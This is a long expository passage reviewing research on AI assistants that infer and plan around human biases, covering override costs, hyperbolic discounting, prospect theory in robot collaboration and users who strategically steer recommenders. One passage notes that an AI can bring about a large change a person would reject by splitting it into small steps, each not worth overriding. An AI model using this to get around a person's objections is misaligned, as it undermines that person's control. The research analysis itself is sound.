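The published proof treats the value of allowing an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. This step may not hold for a hyperbolic discounter, who will value the next state differently once they are in it. The rule still holds if the person discounts every later reward by its delay from the present, as a naive planner does.

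Optimism can make the person override too rarely. Suppose a detour takes two turns, each of which loses 0.2, and overriding the AI loses 0.3. The person allows the first turn because they expect the AI to take their preferred route afterwards, then allows the second for the same reason, and loses 0.4. If overriding the first turn would have ended the detour, they should have done so and lost only 0.3. An AI that plans against a machine-optimistic person can bring about a large change by splitting it into small ones. This helps the person if the AI is right about the task and harms them if it is wrong.

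### What one override reveals

If the AI knew the person's subjective task model and override cost, it could predict every response. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The AI's proposal a then has these consequences:

P(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) if V − Q(a) ≤ c, and T(s′ | s, a*) otherwise.

Çelikok and colleagues call this a *best-response model*, because solving it gives the AI's best response to that person.

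In reality, the AI doesn't know the override cost c or the person's impatience k. Both become hidden parts of the state, so the AI faces a POMDP even when it can see the whole map. Its belief about them changes with every response from the person, and including that belief in the planning makes the problem Bayes-adaptive. With a model of the person, the AI can use one override to update its predictions for the whole town. If it used the standard Bayes-adaptive method, which counts what happened next for each place and each proposal, it would learn nothing about one junction from an override at another.

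In an example with made-up numbers, the AI assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three possible values of the passenger's override cost, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The passenger sees a loss of 0.5 in driving straight past the doughnut shop to the café, and a loss of 0.2 in a detour that avoids the shop.

| Override cost | Direct route (loses 0.5) | Detour (loses 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | overrides | overrides |
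| 0.3 | overrides | allows |
| 0.6 | allows | allows |

The AI tries the direct route and the passenger overrides it. That rules out 0.6 and leaves 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely. If the AI proposes the detour on the next trip, the passenger will allow it with probability 1/2, down from 2/3 before the override. The AI therefore now estimates that this passenger is harder to help.

The direct route is worth trying only if enough trips lie ahead. In this example, the AI scores 10 for reaching the café directly, 8 for reaching it by the detour and 0 if the passenger takes over. For a single trip, the detour is better, with an expected score of 5.3 against 3.3 for the direct route. Over five trips, always proposing the detour scores 26.7 on average, while trying the direct route first and switching to the detour after an override scores 27.3. Bayes-adaptive planning makes this comparison automatically.

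### Searching through candidate passengers

The program can't consider every possible passenger, so it works with a sample:

1. Before the first trip, it draws a large set of candidates, each with a value of k and an override cost. It solves the task as each candidate sees it and stores the results.
2. After every response, it discards the candidates who would have responded differently.
3. To choose a proposal, it simulates the rest of the trip with randomly drawn survivors and compares the average scores. The method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, saves time by concentrating on the proposals that have done well so far.

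The program solves the task in advance because it would not have time to solve hundreds of planning problems while the car is moving. There are infinitely many possible values of k, but a small map has only a finite number of fixed policies, so many candidates behave identically and the sample can represent the rest. If too few candidates remain, the program can make new ones by slightly altering those that are left, and a neural network could then predict their overrides without solving the task again. Neither of the two main experiments needed this, and together they took about 12 hours on a laptop.

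The second step doesn't allow for mistakes, and real people sometimes touch the controls by accident. In the example above, if a passenger with an override cost of 0.6 overrides once by mistake, the AI permanently rules out the correct cost. A noisy-rational version of the rule would be safer, though the AI would learn more slowly. With a β of 10, a passenger with a cost of 0.6 would override the direct route 27% of the time, and one override would lower the probability of 0.6 from 33% to 13% rather than to zero.

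### Hyperbolic values from exponential ones

To predict the passenger's overrides, the program needs the values Q that a hyperbolic discounter would assign to each action. With exponential discounting, the value of a state follows from the values of the states that come next, and standard algorithms rely on this. Hyperbolic discounting has no such shortcut. Çelikok and colleagues borrowed a workaround from Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, which uses the fact that a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential ones:

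1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ for γ from 0 to 1, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1).

When k = 1, w(γ) is 1 everywhere, so the hyperbolic weight is the average of γ^t over all discount factors between 0 and 1. The average of γ is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and so on. The program solves the task for a limited number of exponential discount factors and takes a weighted sum of the results.

The identity is exact for a fixed policy, which is the case Fedus and colleagues prove. A fixed policy yields the same rewards at the same times whatever the discount factor, so averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the values. Çelikok and colleagues state the identity for *optimal* values, where it can fail because different discount factors can have different best policies.

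For example, a passenger with k = 1 can stop now for a snack worth 0.69 or drive on to a fork one step ahead. The fork leads to either a doughnut worth 1 on arrival or a lunch worth 2 one step later. The passenger currently values the doughnut at 1/2 and the lunch at 2/3. Driving on is therefore worth at most 0.67, so the passenger takes the snack. If the program instead averages the optimal values under exponential discounting, it gets a different answer. The best plan is the doughnut, worth γ, for discount factors below 0.5, and the lunch, worth 2γ², for those above 0.5. The average over all discount factors is 0.125 + 0.583, or 0.71, so the program wrongly predicts that the passenger will drive on. The error arises because the average includes the doughnut for some discount factors and the lunch for others, although a single passenger can't have both.

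Errors of this kind always overestimate a value, because choosing the best plan separately for each discount factor gives a value at least as high as using one plan for all of them. They are harmless in a simulation that computes both the passenger's choices and the AI's predictions this way, since the two will agree. With a real passenger, they could cause wrong predictions wherever important choices remain further along the route.

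Schultheis and colleagues note that the method's policy ignores how much time has passed. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) call the method "theoretically incoherent" because its goal resets at every step and need not match any single goal set at the start. They add the elapsed time to the state and change the weights as time passes. Programs trained this way beat the original method in 39 of 50 Atari video games.

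This objection matters most for a program that has to carry out a plan made at the start. A tempted passenger does reset, because they value the doughnut afresh at the door of the shop. A method that resets at every step is therefore a reasonable way to predict such a person, and its real weakness is that it overestimates values. Skalse and Abate also point out that when preferences change over time, there is no single sense in which one policy is better than another. "Optimal hyperbolic value" therefore has no definite meaning unless the modeller specifies whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

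### The passenger and the doughnut shop

Çelikok and colleagues tested the AI in two simulations, with no real people, and repeated each experiment with 19 random seeds. The simulated people followed the override rule exactly, and their true characteristics were within the range the AI considered. The experiments therefore show whether the AI can identify and help a person of the kind it expects, but not how well it would help anyone else.

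The first simulation, Food Truck, is the town with the restaurants. The vegan café has a reward of −10 on entering and +20 on leaving, so its benefits come late. The AI discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.95, but Çelikok and colleagues scored its results without discounting. The AI started with 2,000 candidates, one for each combination of 400 values of k and five override costs. The passenger was extremely impatient, with a true k of 7.5, so a reward counts for 12% of its value when it is one step away and 1.3% when it is ten steps away.

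| Override cost | What the passenger does | What the AI learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.01) | overrides every disagreement | drive to the doughnut shop |
| Medium (0.21) | allows the detour but not the direct route | take the detour to the café, two steps longer |
| High (0.4 or more) | allows either route | drive directly to the café |

At the medium cost, the AI tried the direct route in the first episodes, and the passenger overrode it. The AI then switched to the detour, and the score rose sharply. As in the five-trip example, it was worth risking an early override because the AI could learn from it.

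The detour worked only for override costs from 0.21 to about 0.4. The override rule implies that, by the passenger's own valuation, the detour lost slightly more than 0.2 and the direct route about 0.4. These losses are small because someone with a k of 7.5 puts very little weight on anything that isn't immediate.

Çelikok and colleagues tried six kinds of passenger, combining a high or low k with three levels of override penalty. Passengers with a low k agreed with the AI and never overrode it. Only one kind, with a high k and a medium penalty, needed an AI that understood them. With the other five, an AI that headed for the café and gave way when the passenger took over would have ended up at the same restaurant, though it might have incurred more override penalties. How useful the method would be in practice depends on how many people are like that one kind of passenger, which can't be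 determined from the simulation.

Alice's walk to the café, which ended with a doughnut, shows why the medium override cost matters. With the made-up values in that example, the long way was worth 0.3 less to her than the short way at the start (1.2 against 1.5), and at the shop door, walking past was worth 2 less than going in (3 against 5). If a car were driving her and her override cost were 1, she would let it take the long way but not drive past the shop. She wouldn't see the long way as help, because she is naive and expects to resist the doughnuts. To her it is just a slower route that is too much trouble to object to. If overriding took no effort, the car couldn't help her. This is a problem for designers, who have good reasons to make an autonomous machine easy to override.

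The AI also never learns exactly what its passenger is like. If the passenger allows the direct route, they may be patient, or they may be tempted but unwilling to take the wheel. The AI should drive to the café either way. For the same reason, Çelikok and colleagues claim only that, given a good model space, their method can find a model that is useful for helping a person, not that it can identify the true model of how that person decides.

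### When one side has the odds wrong

In the second simulation, Food Shelter, the two sides discount in the same way but disagree about risk. They jointly control a character on a small grid. Food appears in random places and is worth 1. The shelter collapses with probability 0.1, and each step then carries a penalty of 0.1 until the character goes back to rebuild it. Every move has a 10% chance of failing and sending the character to a random neighbouring square.

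The simulated person overestimates this chance by ε for straight moves and 2ε for diagonal ones. Çelikok and colleagues set ε to 0.45, so the person believed that straight moves fail 55% of the time and diagonal moves always fail. They chose this extreme error because it had led to the worst human performance in an earlier study of the same task. The person's override cost was low, at 0.05, and the AI received a penalty of 0.2 for each override.

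The AI knew the true odds but not the person's error or override cost. It began with 1,200 candidate models of the person, which combined 12 levels of error with 100 override costs, and identified the right one within about the first 10 of 100 steps. It then proposed diagonal moves in states where the person would allow them, and avoided proposals the person would override. It consistently scored higher than the person would have alone, and higher than a "naive" AI that ignored the person and followed its own plan.

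Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the person knew the true odds and the AI had exaggerated ones. The naive AI did very badly, because the person kept overriding it and it lost 0.2 each time. The AI that modelled the person soon learned which proposals the person would accept, and performed about as well as the person alone. Çelikok and colleagues describe this as the person teaching the AI a better policy.

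That is true of the AI's behaviour, but its picture of the task stayed wrong. Even an AI that knew the person's model from the start still had the wrong odds for every move. It did well because it could foresee the overrides and acted to avoid them. The method gives the AI no way to tell which side is mistaken, and the good result depended on a person who was quick to object. With a much higher override cost, the same rule implies that a correct person would let most of the AI's bad proposals pass.

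In another test, the person and the AI both had the true odds. The naive AI still did worse than the AI that modelled the person, because its tree search was approximate and sometimes picked poor moves. The other AI could predict the person's objections, which in effect gave it a check on its own planning.

In both simulations, the AI and the person always agreed on what state they were in. If they also disagree about the state, the AI may have to spend time changing the person's beliefs before the person will accept its help.

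Çelikok and colleagues cite indirect evidence from real behaviour. Experiments by Avshalom Elmalech and others found that advice systems sometimes get better results from imperfect advice than from optimal advice that people find hard to follow. This supports proposing a detour, but the experiments didn't test the override rule or whether the AI can infer someone's override cost.

### An AI that announces its whole plan first

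The override game and the Food Shelter task both come from *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017), which studied an AI and a person who want the same thing but disagree about how the world works. In that version, the AI commits to a complete policy at the start. The person sees the policy and chooses the best response according to their own, possibly mistaken, view of the world. The AI knows this view exactly.

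An AI that can commit to a policy can announce one that involves chance. Suppose the person expects a loss of 0.5 from driving in the fast lane, and the effort of overriding counts as a loss of 0.3. A person who sees the AI choose the fast lane will override it. But if the AI announces that it will pick the fast lane half the time, and the person has to decide before seeing which lane it picks, the expected loss is only 0.25 and the person does not override. In the simulations of Dimitrakakis and colleagues, such mixed policies did slightly better than fixed ones. Finding the best commitment is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so they used an approximate method that works backwards from the last step.

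The tests used simulated people in two tasks, Food Shelter and a highway where faster lanes carry a higher risk of an accident. On the highway, the person overestimates that risk and prefers too slow a lane. In both tasks, an AI that knew about the person's error did considerably better than one that assumed the person was right about the world. When the penalty for overriding was small, the second AI did even worse than leaving the person in full control, although its own view of the world was correct. The person overrode it to do what they would have done anyway, and incurred the penalties as well.

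Çelikok and colleagues argue that real people usually see what a machine is doing now, not its entire policy, so their model drops the AI's commitment to a policy. It also has the AI infer the person's view and override cost during the task. Dimitrakakis and colleagues had named both changes as next steps. The newer model needs the machine-optimistic assumption because someone who can't see the AI's plan has to guess it. The person in the older model is wrong only about the world, but a machine-optimistic person can also be wrong about the AI.

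One NIPS reviewer of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017) called the experiments "cursory", and another suggested testing the method on real-world data. The work on centaurs made the theory more general but also relied on simulated people in small grids.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Helper-AI Design*, a report on an internship that Dimitrakakis supervised, Duroselle (2017) had already tried to infer a person's view of the world, also using simulated people. Duroselle found it fairly easy to pick the likeliest view from a short list, assuming noisy-rational choices, but much harder without a list. Standard methods for inferring rewards failed to predict what the person would do next, and some quite different views of the world led to exactly the same behaviour in every situation. Duroselle concluded that estimating the person's true view was impossible and proposed sorting people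 into groups that behave alike, which is enough to predict their responses. Knowing the group is therefore enough for an AI that only has to decide which proposals to make, though not for one meant to talk the person out of their mistake, which would have to know what the mistake was.

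## A robot that expects its partner to misjudge risk

The simulated person in Food Shelter misjudged the odds by an amount the researchers chose. When real people misjudge odds, they tend to follow a pattern that psychologists have measured, and *cumulative prospect theory* (CPT) expresses this pattern as a formula. A robot can use the formula to predict when its partner will turn down the option with the higher expected reward. Noisy-rational choice can't make that prediction, because it always gives the better of two options at least an even chance of being chosen.

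### From a gamble to a prediction

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, published the formula along with the parameter values that are now standard. The values are medians from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums. The students received a flat fee, so the gambles were hypothetical.

The calculation starts from a *reference point*, the outcome that a person regards as neutral. Anything better is a gain and anything worse is a loss, so a $50 bonus is a loss to someone who was counting on $100. A *value function* then converts each gain or loss x into how much it matters:

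- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size, an effect called *loss aversion*.

*Probability weighting* replaces each probability p with

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, and an 80% chance gets 0.61, while certainty keeps its full weight of 1.

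Suppose someone can have $100 for sure or an 80% chance of $130. The gamble has the higher expected value, at $104. But the sure $100 has a prospect value of 100^0.88, or 57.5, and the gamble has a prospect value of 0.607 × 130^0.88, or 44.0, so the model predicts that they take the $100. The 0.607 is the weight the model gives to the 80% chance. Without this probability weighting, the gamble would have a prospect value of 58.0, slightly more than the sure $100.

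With more than two outcomes, distorting each probability separately leads to absurd predictions. For example, if a die pays between $95 and $100 depending on the face, each face gets a weight of 0.24, the six weights add up to 1.43, and the model predicts that people prefer the die to a sure $100. CPT avoids this by ranking the outcomes. The weight of a gain is w(chance of doing at least this well) minus w(chance of doing better), and the weight of a loss is calculated the same way, starting from the worst outcome.

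Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the method with a game in which a player rolls a die, wins the number of dollars shown if it is even, and pays that number if it is odd. With the standard parameters, the results are:

| Roll | Probability | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (win $6) | 0.17 | 0.24 | 4.84 |
| 4 (win $4) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 3.39 |
| 2 (win $2) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.84 |
| 1 (lose $1) | 0.17 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
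| 3 (lose $3) | 0.17 | 0.12 | −5.92 |
| 5 (lose $5) | 0.17 | 0.23 | −9.27 |

The model gives the best and worst results more weight than their probabilities. The game pays 50 cents a roll on average, but its prospect value is −1.4, so the model predicts that people will refuse to play.

CPT predicts that people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

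### Stopping at a yellow light

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues gave a robot this model of its human partner in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020). They kept the noisy-rational formula but replaced each action's expected reward with its prospect value, calculated with weights rescaled to add up to 1. They compared this "risk-aware" model with the ordinary noisy-rational one.

In the first study, 30 people recruited online answered questions about a scenario in which they are driving to return a rental car and the light ahead has just turned yellow. Accelerating risks a $500 ticket if the light turns red, while stopping means returning the car late and paying a fine. A self-driving car waiting to turn across their path would need to know whether they will stop.

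The researchers varied three things:

- **Risk:** the light turned red 5% or 95% of the time.
- **Information:** participants received the exact probability, or a record of earlier drivers (19 red lights in 380 attempts, for example), or no figures at all.
- **Time:** participants had eight seconds to decide, or as long as they liked.

In every condition, most people chose to stop. The share was between 55% and 80% in the eight conditions that gave some information about the odds, according to a later version of the paper (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2021). Stopping was the better choice when the light usually turned red, but not when it rarely did.

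The standard parameters can explain the mistake. A 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.11, so a 5% chance of a $500 ticket feels as bad as a certain fine of about $41, although its expected cost is $25. A driver facing a late fee of $30 would therefore stop. Drivers can make this mistake even when they know the odds. People who had been told that the chance was 5% still mostly stopped, so a car that corrected their estimate might not change what they did.

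The researchers fitted both models to the pooled answers and measured how far each model's predicted proportions were from the real ones, using the logarithm of the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3, where lower is better. These scores correspond to typical errors of roughly 4 and 13 percentage points. When the light usually turned red, the models did not differ significantly. The risk-aware model's whole advantage came from the low-risk conditions, in which most people chose the worse option.

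This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers scored the models on the same answers used to fit them. The noisy-rational model has one adjustable number and the risk-aware model has six, so the risk-aware model was bound to fit at least as well. The comparison shows that CPT can represent drivers who stop too often, but not that it would have predicted their choices.

### Two towers

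In the second task, a person and a robot arm stack five cups. A stable tower takes longer to build, never falls and earns 20 points. An unstable tower is quicker to build and earns 105 points, but collapses 80% of the time. A collapsed tower earns nothing, according to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the study. The unstable tower is therefore worth 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower.

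Kwon and colleagues first showed 50 people online videos in which one unstable tower in five survived, then asked which tower they would build. The stable tower was the worse option, but 84% chose it. The noisy-rational model cannot predict a majority for the worse option, so the closest it can come is an even split, and it scored −1.3, about the same as a coin toss. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 (lower is better), and its prediction was within about one percentage point of the actual share.

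The researchers report that this difference is highly statistically significant, but their test has 29 degrees of freedom. That matches the 30 sets of parameter values they drew with a random search method, *Metropolis-Hastings*, rather than the 50 people. The test therefore seems to measure how consistently the search favoured one model. Drawing more sets would make the result more significant without adding any participants.

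The in-person study is more informative because the robot had to act on its prediction. Before reaching for a cup, it averaged its own reward over its partner's possible choices, as the car did with its passenger, and picked the motion with the best average. Suppose reaching for the same cup as the person wastes five seconds, and the person will build the stable tower 75% of the time. A robot that prepares for the stable tower loses 1.25 seconds on average, while one that prepares for the unstable tower loses 3.75. A noisy-rational robot that gives the unstable tower a 51% chance will prepare for it every time, so it loses 3.75 seconds on average even though it considers the two towers almost equally likely.

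Ten people from Stanford University took part, six of whom had worked with the robot before. Each first built ten practice towers, which taught them how often the unstable tower fell. They then built one tower with each version of the robot. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot kept reaching for cups that people wanted, and one participant complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

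| Measure | t (9 degrees of freedom) | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the tower | 2.89 | 0.91 |
| Distance the arm travelled | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| How efficient the robot seemed | 3.01 | 0.95 |
| Which robot people preferred | 2.09 | 0.66 |

All four differences favoured the risk-aware robot. The standardised effect is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people, and values around 0.8 are usually called large. With only ten participants, these estimates are imprecise. Kwon and colleagues report the distance result as significant at the 5% level, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052, just above that threshold. On average, participants also rated the risk-aware robot as more enjoyable and better at understanding people, but these differences were not statistically significant.

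The study supports the claim that a robot works better with people when it correctly predicts a cautious choice. It gives less support to prospect theory itself, because a robot that had only counted the online answers would also have prepared for the stable tower. The robot also learned nothing about its individual partner. The researchers fitted the models to groups, and they describe no step in which the robot revises its parameters after seeing its partner choose. In the final trials, it would have made the same prediction for someone who had built the unstable tower in every practice round as for someone who had never built it.

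### Where the model earns its extra parameters

The tasks in both studies offered options with similar expected rewards. When Kwon and colleagues made one option in the driving task much better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so a robot has little need for prospect theory to predict their choices. In a follow-up with simulated drivers and a light that usually turned red, the two models again did equally well for drivers who mostly stopped. The risk-aware model did better only for drivers who recklessly accelerated.

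The model is therefore useful when a person misjudges the odds enough to reverse their choice and the robot's best move depends on that choice. But when two options are nearly equal, the prediction depends heavily on the exact parameters. With the standard parameters, the unstable tower has a prospect value of 15.7 and the stable tower 14.0. The theory then predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, which most people avoided, because it overweights the 20% chance of success. The fitted model could match people's choices only with different parameter values.

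### Who decides what counts as a loss?

Kwon and colleagues treated zero points as neutral. A participant might instead regard the safe 20 points as already theirs, in which case a collapse is a loss of 20. Or they might have hoped for 40 points by now, because an earlier tower fell. Tversky and Kahneman note that no formal theory explains how people frame a choice in this way, so whoever builds the robot has to pick a reference point. With the standard parameters, the choice of reference point changes the prediction twice:

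| Reference point | Stable tower | Unstable tower | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14.0 | 15.7 | unstable |
| 20 points | 0 | −8.0 | stable |
| 40 points | −31.4 | −28.4 | unstable |

In the last row, even the stable tower leaves the person short, so they gamble on catching up.

This is harder in a task with many steps, because someone might judge each step against the one before, against their hopes at the start, or against what another player has earned. Kwon and colleagues' method for longer tasks first calculates the value of every future state using ordinary expected reward, then applies the distortions only to the current choice. The person in this model misjudges the current risk but plans as though they will judge later risks correctly. Whether a future counts as a gain or a loss depends on where the designer set zero on the reward scale. In ordinary reinforcement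 learning, subtracting a point from the reward at every step of a fixed-length task leaves the best policy unchanged, but here it could turn gains into losses and reverse the predicted choice.

The researchers tried this method on 17 people who played two maze games without a robot. Players could see the rewards in two versions of each maze and knew they had a 95% chance of being in one and a 5% chance of being in the other. The researchers fitted both models to each player separately on one maze and tested them on the other. The risk-aware model predicted the new choices better on average, which is the paper's best evidence that the approach can capture something about an individual.

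The players' choices also fit prospect theory's standard parameters, with zero as the reference point. Twelve of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a sure 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. The gamble's prospect value is 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the sure points. Fifteen chose about 0.9 points over a likely 1.6 with a 5% risk of losing 10, as the theory also predicts. The formula can therefore apply to points in a maze as well as to money, at least when players know the odds and the rewards have an obvious zero.

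Outside experiments, people usually learn the odds by trial and error, as the cup stackers did in practice. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, note that many studies of odds learned this way have found the opposite distortion, in which people give rare events too little weight. This might partly explain why the cup stackers were less drawn to the unstable tower than the standard parameters imply. Whether loss aversion also changes is less clear. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, found no credible difference, but few of the available studies included gambles with both gains and losses.

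### How stable the numbers are

Imai and colleagues combined 812 estimates of prospect-theory parameters from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. On average, people respond too weakly to differences in probability and value each extra dollar less than the last, as the theory predicts. They estimated a 99.2% probability that a new study would find the weak response to probability, and a 95.4% probability that it would find the declining value of extra money for gains. The sizes of these effects are much harder to predict. Known differences between studies explained about half of the variation in how quickly extra money loses its value, but only about a fifth of the variation in probability weighting. The strongest predictor was the method used to ask the questions, which should not matter under the theory.

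The average exponent for gains was about 0.67, well below the standard 0.88. That difference changes the theory's prediction for the two towers. With the other parameters unchanged, an exponent of 0.67 gives the stable tower a value of 7.4 and the unstable tower 5.9, which matches what people did. A designer who took the parameters from the literature could have got either answer. Estimates of loss aversion vary less. Brown, Imai and colleagues averaged 607 of them in the Journal of Economic Literature and got 1.96, a little below the standard 2.25.

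A robot working with one person needs that person's own parameters, but the evidence suggests these are hard to measure reliably. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gambles again in a later session, their answers correlated with their earlier ones at only 0.55. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, using data from more than 579,000 people. Tasks in which people choose between gambles or similar options had an estimated reliability of 0.25, so about three-quarters of the variation between people in a single test was random error. Asking people how willing they are to take risks was more reliable, at 0.61. But their answers correlated with behaviour in the tasks at only about 0.1, so a robot couldn't use a questionnaire as a substitute.

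Some of this instability comes from noisy estimates rather than from people changing. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* studies models of how people respond to rewards, not versions of prospect theory. Fitting the models to two sessions together instead of separately raised the average correlation between the sessions' parameter estimates from 0.43 to 0.64. A robot could use the same method with a long-term partner, but it wouldn't help with a stranger.

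A robot that misjudges its partner's attitude to risk can damage the partnership. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) steered participants towards either seeking or avoiding risk, then paired them with a robot that assumed the right attitude or the opposite one. Teams earned less and completed fewer tasks when the robot assumed the wrong attitude, with both simulated and real people. The real participants also found that robot less trustworthy, and their trust in it fell over time. Assuming the opposite attitude is a gross error, though, and a robot might detect it quickly.

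Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to fit the theory to ten individuals working with a robot. Each person held a handle and had half a second to push it to a target. On each attempt the robot either helped or shoved the handle sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a shove, from 10% to 90%. Participants could relax, or make the effort to brace against a shove that might not come.

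Five people braced almost regardless of the odds, and five braced more often as a shove became more likely. An average of all ten would have described neither group. The fitted weighting parameters depended heavily on the starting values used in the fitting procedure, and for six people one parameter ended up at the edge of its permitted range. A two-parameter logistic regression, which makes no psychological assumptions, produced similar curves.

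People who weighed the odds tended to brace too seldom when the probability was 10% and too often when it was 90%. Lin and colleagues call this broadly consistent with prospect theory, but the theory's standard weighting curve shows the opposite pattern, overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. How often someone braces also depends on how much they mind the effort, so it doesn't directly measure how they see the odds.

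A robot in this task would probably benefit more from identifying which of the two groups its partner belongs to than from estimating four parameters, and a few attempts at low odds might be enough to identify the group. It would also help to know why the partner behaves that way. One of the people who always braced explained, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance." The standard formula does not represent this view of the robot.

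## People who reason about the AI that is studying them

The participant who braced against every shove was acting on an opinion of the robot. People who know that an AI is learning from them can also use their actions to tell or teach it something, or choose them based on what they expect it to do next. Hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory do not model this reasoning. The machine-optimistic passenger had a view of the car, but it was only a fixed expectation that the car would later agree with them.

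### When an answer is a message

*Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee et al., 2020) gives the example of someone who doesn't care for the first Hobbit film but presses "like" in the hope that a recommendation service will suggest other fantasy films. Suppose the service starts with even odds that a viewer enjoyed the film, and assumes that 90% of people who enjoyed it press "like" and 10% of the others do. A "like" then raises the probability of enjoyment to 0.90. If 80% of the people who didn't enjoy it actually press "like" to ask for more fantasy, the correct probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. Bayes' rule still applies, but the forward model has to include what the person expects the AI to do with their answer.

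Colella and colleagues tested whether people steer like this, and whether it helps them. A program searched for the highest point of a hidden curve by picking a position and asking a participant for the curve's height there. The participant could see both the curve and the program's current estimate of it, and could give a false height. Exaggerating the height at one position, for example, could draw the program away from a minor peak and into an unexplored stretch. Most answers were far from the true height. The program found higher points, and found them faster, with the 21 participants' answers than with accurate ones. Only two participants did worse than the accurate baseline.

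The program interpreted every answer literally, so the improvement came entirely from people anticipating how it would react. Most of them had technical backgrounds, and the display made the program's reactions unusually easy to predict. In a small pilot without the display, people were much worse at steering the program.

Ordinary users also do this. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, 2024) reports a survey, given after a laboratory experiment with a custom-built music player, in which nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to recommendation systems in everyday life. Some ignore things they like so that the system won't recommend too many similar ones. A literal inverse model would infer that they dislike those things.

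### Levels of reasoning

A person who steers an AI has a model of it, and an AI that takes the steering into account has a model of that model. These layers could continue indefinitely, but *level-k reasoning* stops them at a chosen depth. A level-0 player ignores the other player. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. The economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the idea in the 1990s from experiments on how people predict one another's moves in games.

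Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, describe a person and an AI who have to put out a fire. They need both a hydrant and an extinguisher, each can fetch only one, and they can't talk. The number of steps each would need is:

| | Hydrant | Extinguisher |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 8 | 9 |
| AI | 7 | 12 |

At level 0, both head for the hydrant, which is closer. A level-1 player expects this and goes for the extinguisher. A level-2 AI expects the person to leave it the hydrant. If the fire goes out when the slower player arrives, the results are:

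| | Person at level 0 (hydrant) | Person at level 1 (extinguisher) |
|---|---|---|
| AI at level 0 (hydrant) | both want the hydrant | 9 steps |
| AI at level 1 (extinguisher) | 12 steps | both want the extinguisher |
| AI at level 2 (hydrant) | both want the hydrant | 9 steps |

Reasoning more deeply doesn't always help. The level-2 AI does well with a person who reasons about the AI and fails with one who doesn't, so it needs an accurate model of how its partner reasons. The person also needs to know how the AI reasons, but can't tell a level-2 AI from a level-0 AI by watching it play, because both make exactly the same moves here.

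### Answering in order to teach

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) built a system that models its user as steering it, described in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*. The system tries to find a target word the user has in mind by asking whether other words are relevant to it. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and gets feedback only on that one. The learner has to balance options that already look good against options it has little feedback on.

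The system represents each word by a list of numbers, x, that captures aspects of its meaning. It tries to learn a matching list of weights, θ, that gives the importance of each aspect to the user's target. For a passive user, who simply reports whether a word is relevant, the model is

P(yes | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·θ)),

where x·θ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. After every answer, the system updates its belief about θ. It then draws one θ at random from that belief and asks about the word that would be most relevant if that θ were correct.

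A planning user thinks about which question each answer will lead to. If they look one question ahead, the probability of answer y is

P(y | θ) ∝ exp(β × expected relevance of the next word if the answer is y).

This is noisy-rational choice applied to answers. The relevance of the current word does not affect the choice of answer, because the system has already asked about that word and no answer can change that.

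In one example, ten options lie in a row, and relevance has a low peak towards the left and a higher one towards the right. The system first asks about an option between the peaks that has a 6% chance of being relevant. A passive user will almost certainly answer no, but a planning user's best answer is yes, because it makes the system more likely to ask next about an option near the higher peak.

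A system that accounts for this can learn much faster. For example, a user might be asked about one of two unrelated options, A and B, and answer yes about A. If the system models the user as answering passively, the yes is weak evidence that A is good and no evidence about B, so the system has to ask about each several times. If it models the user as a perfectly reliable planner, one answer is enough, because such a user would say yes only to keep the system on A and so must prefer A to B.

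Since people may do either, Peltola and colleagues combine the two models:

P(y | θ, α) = (1 − α) × P(y | passive, θ) + α × P(y | planning, θ).

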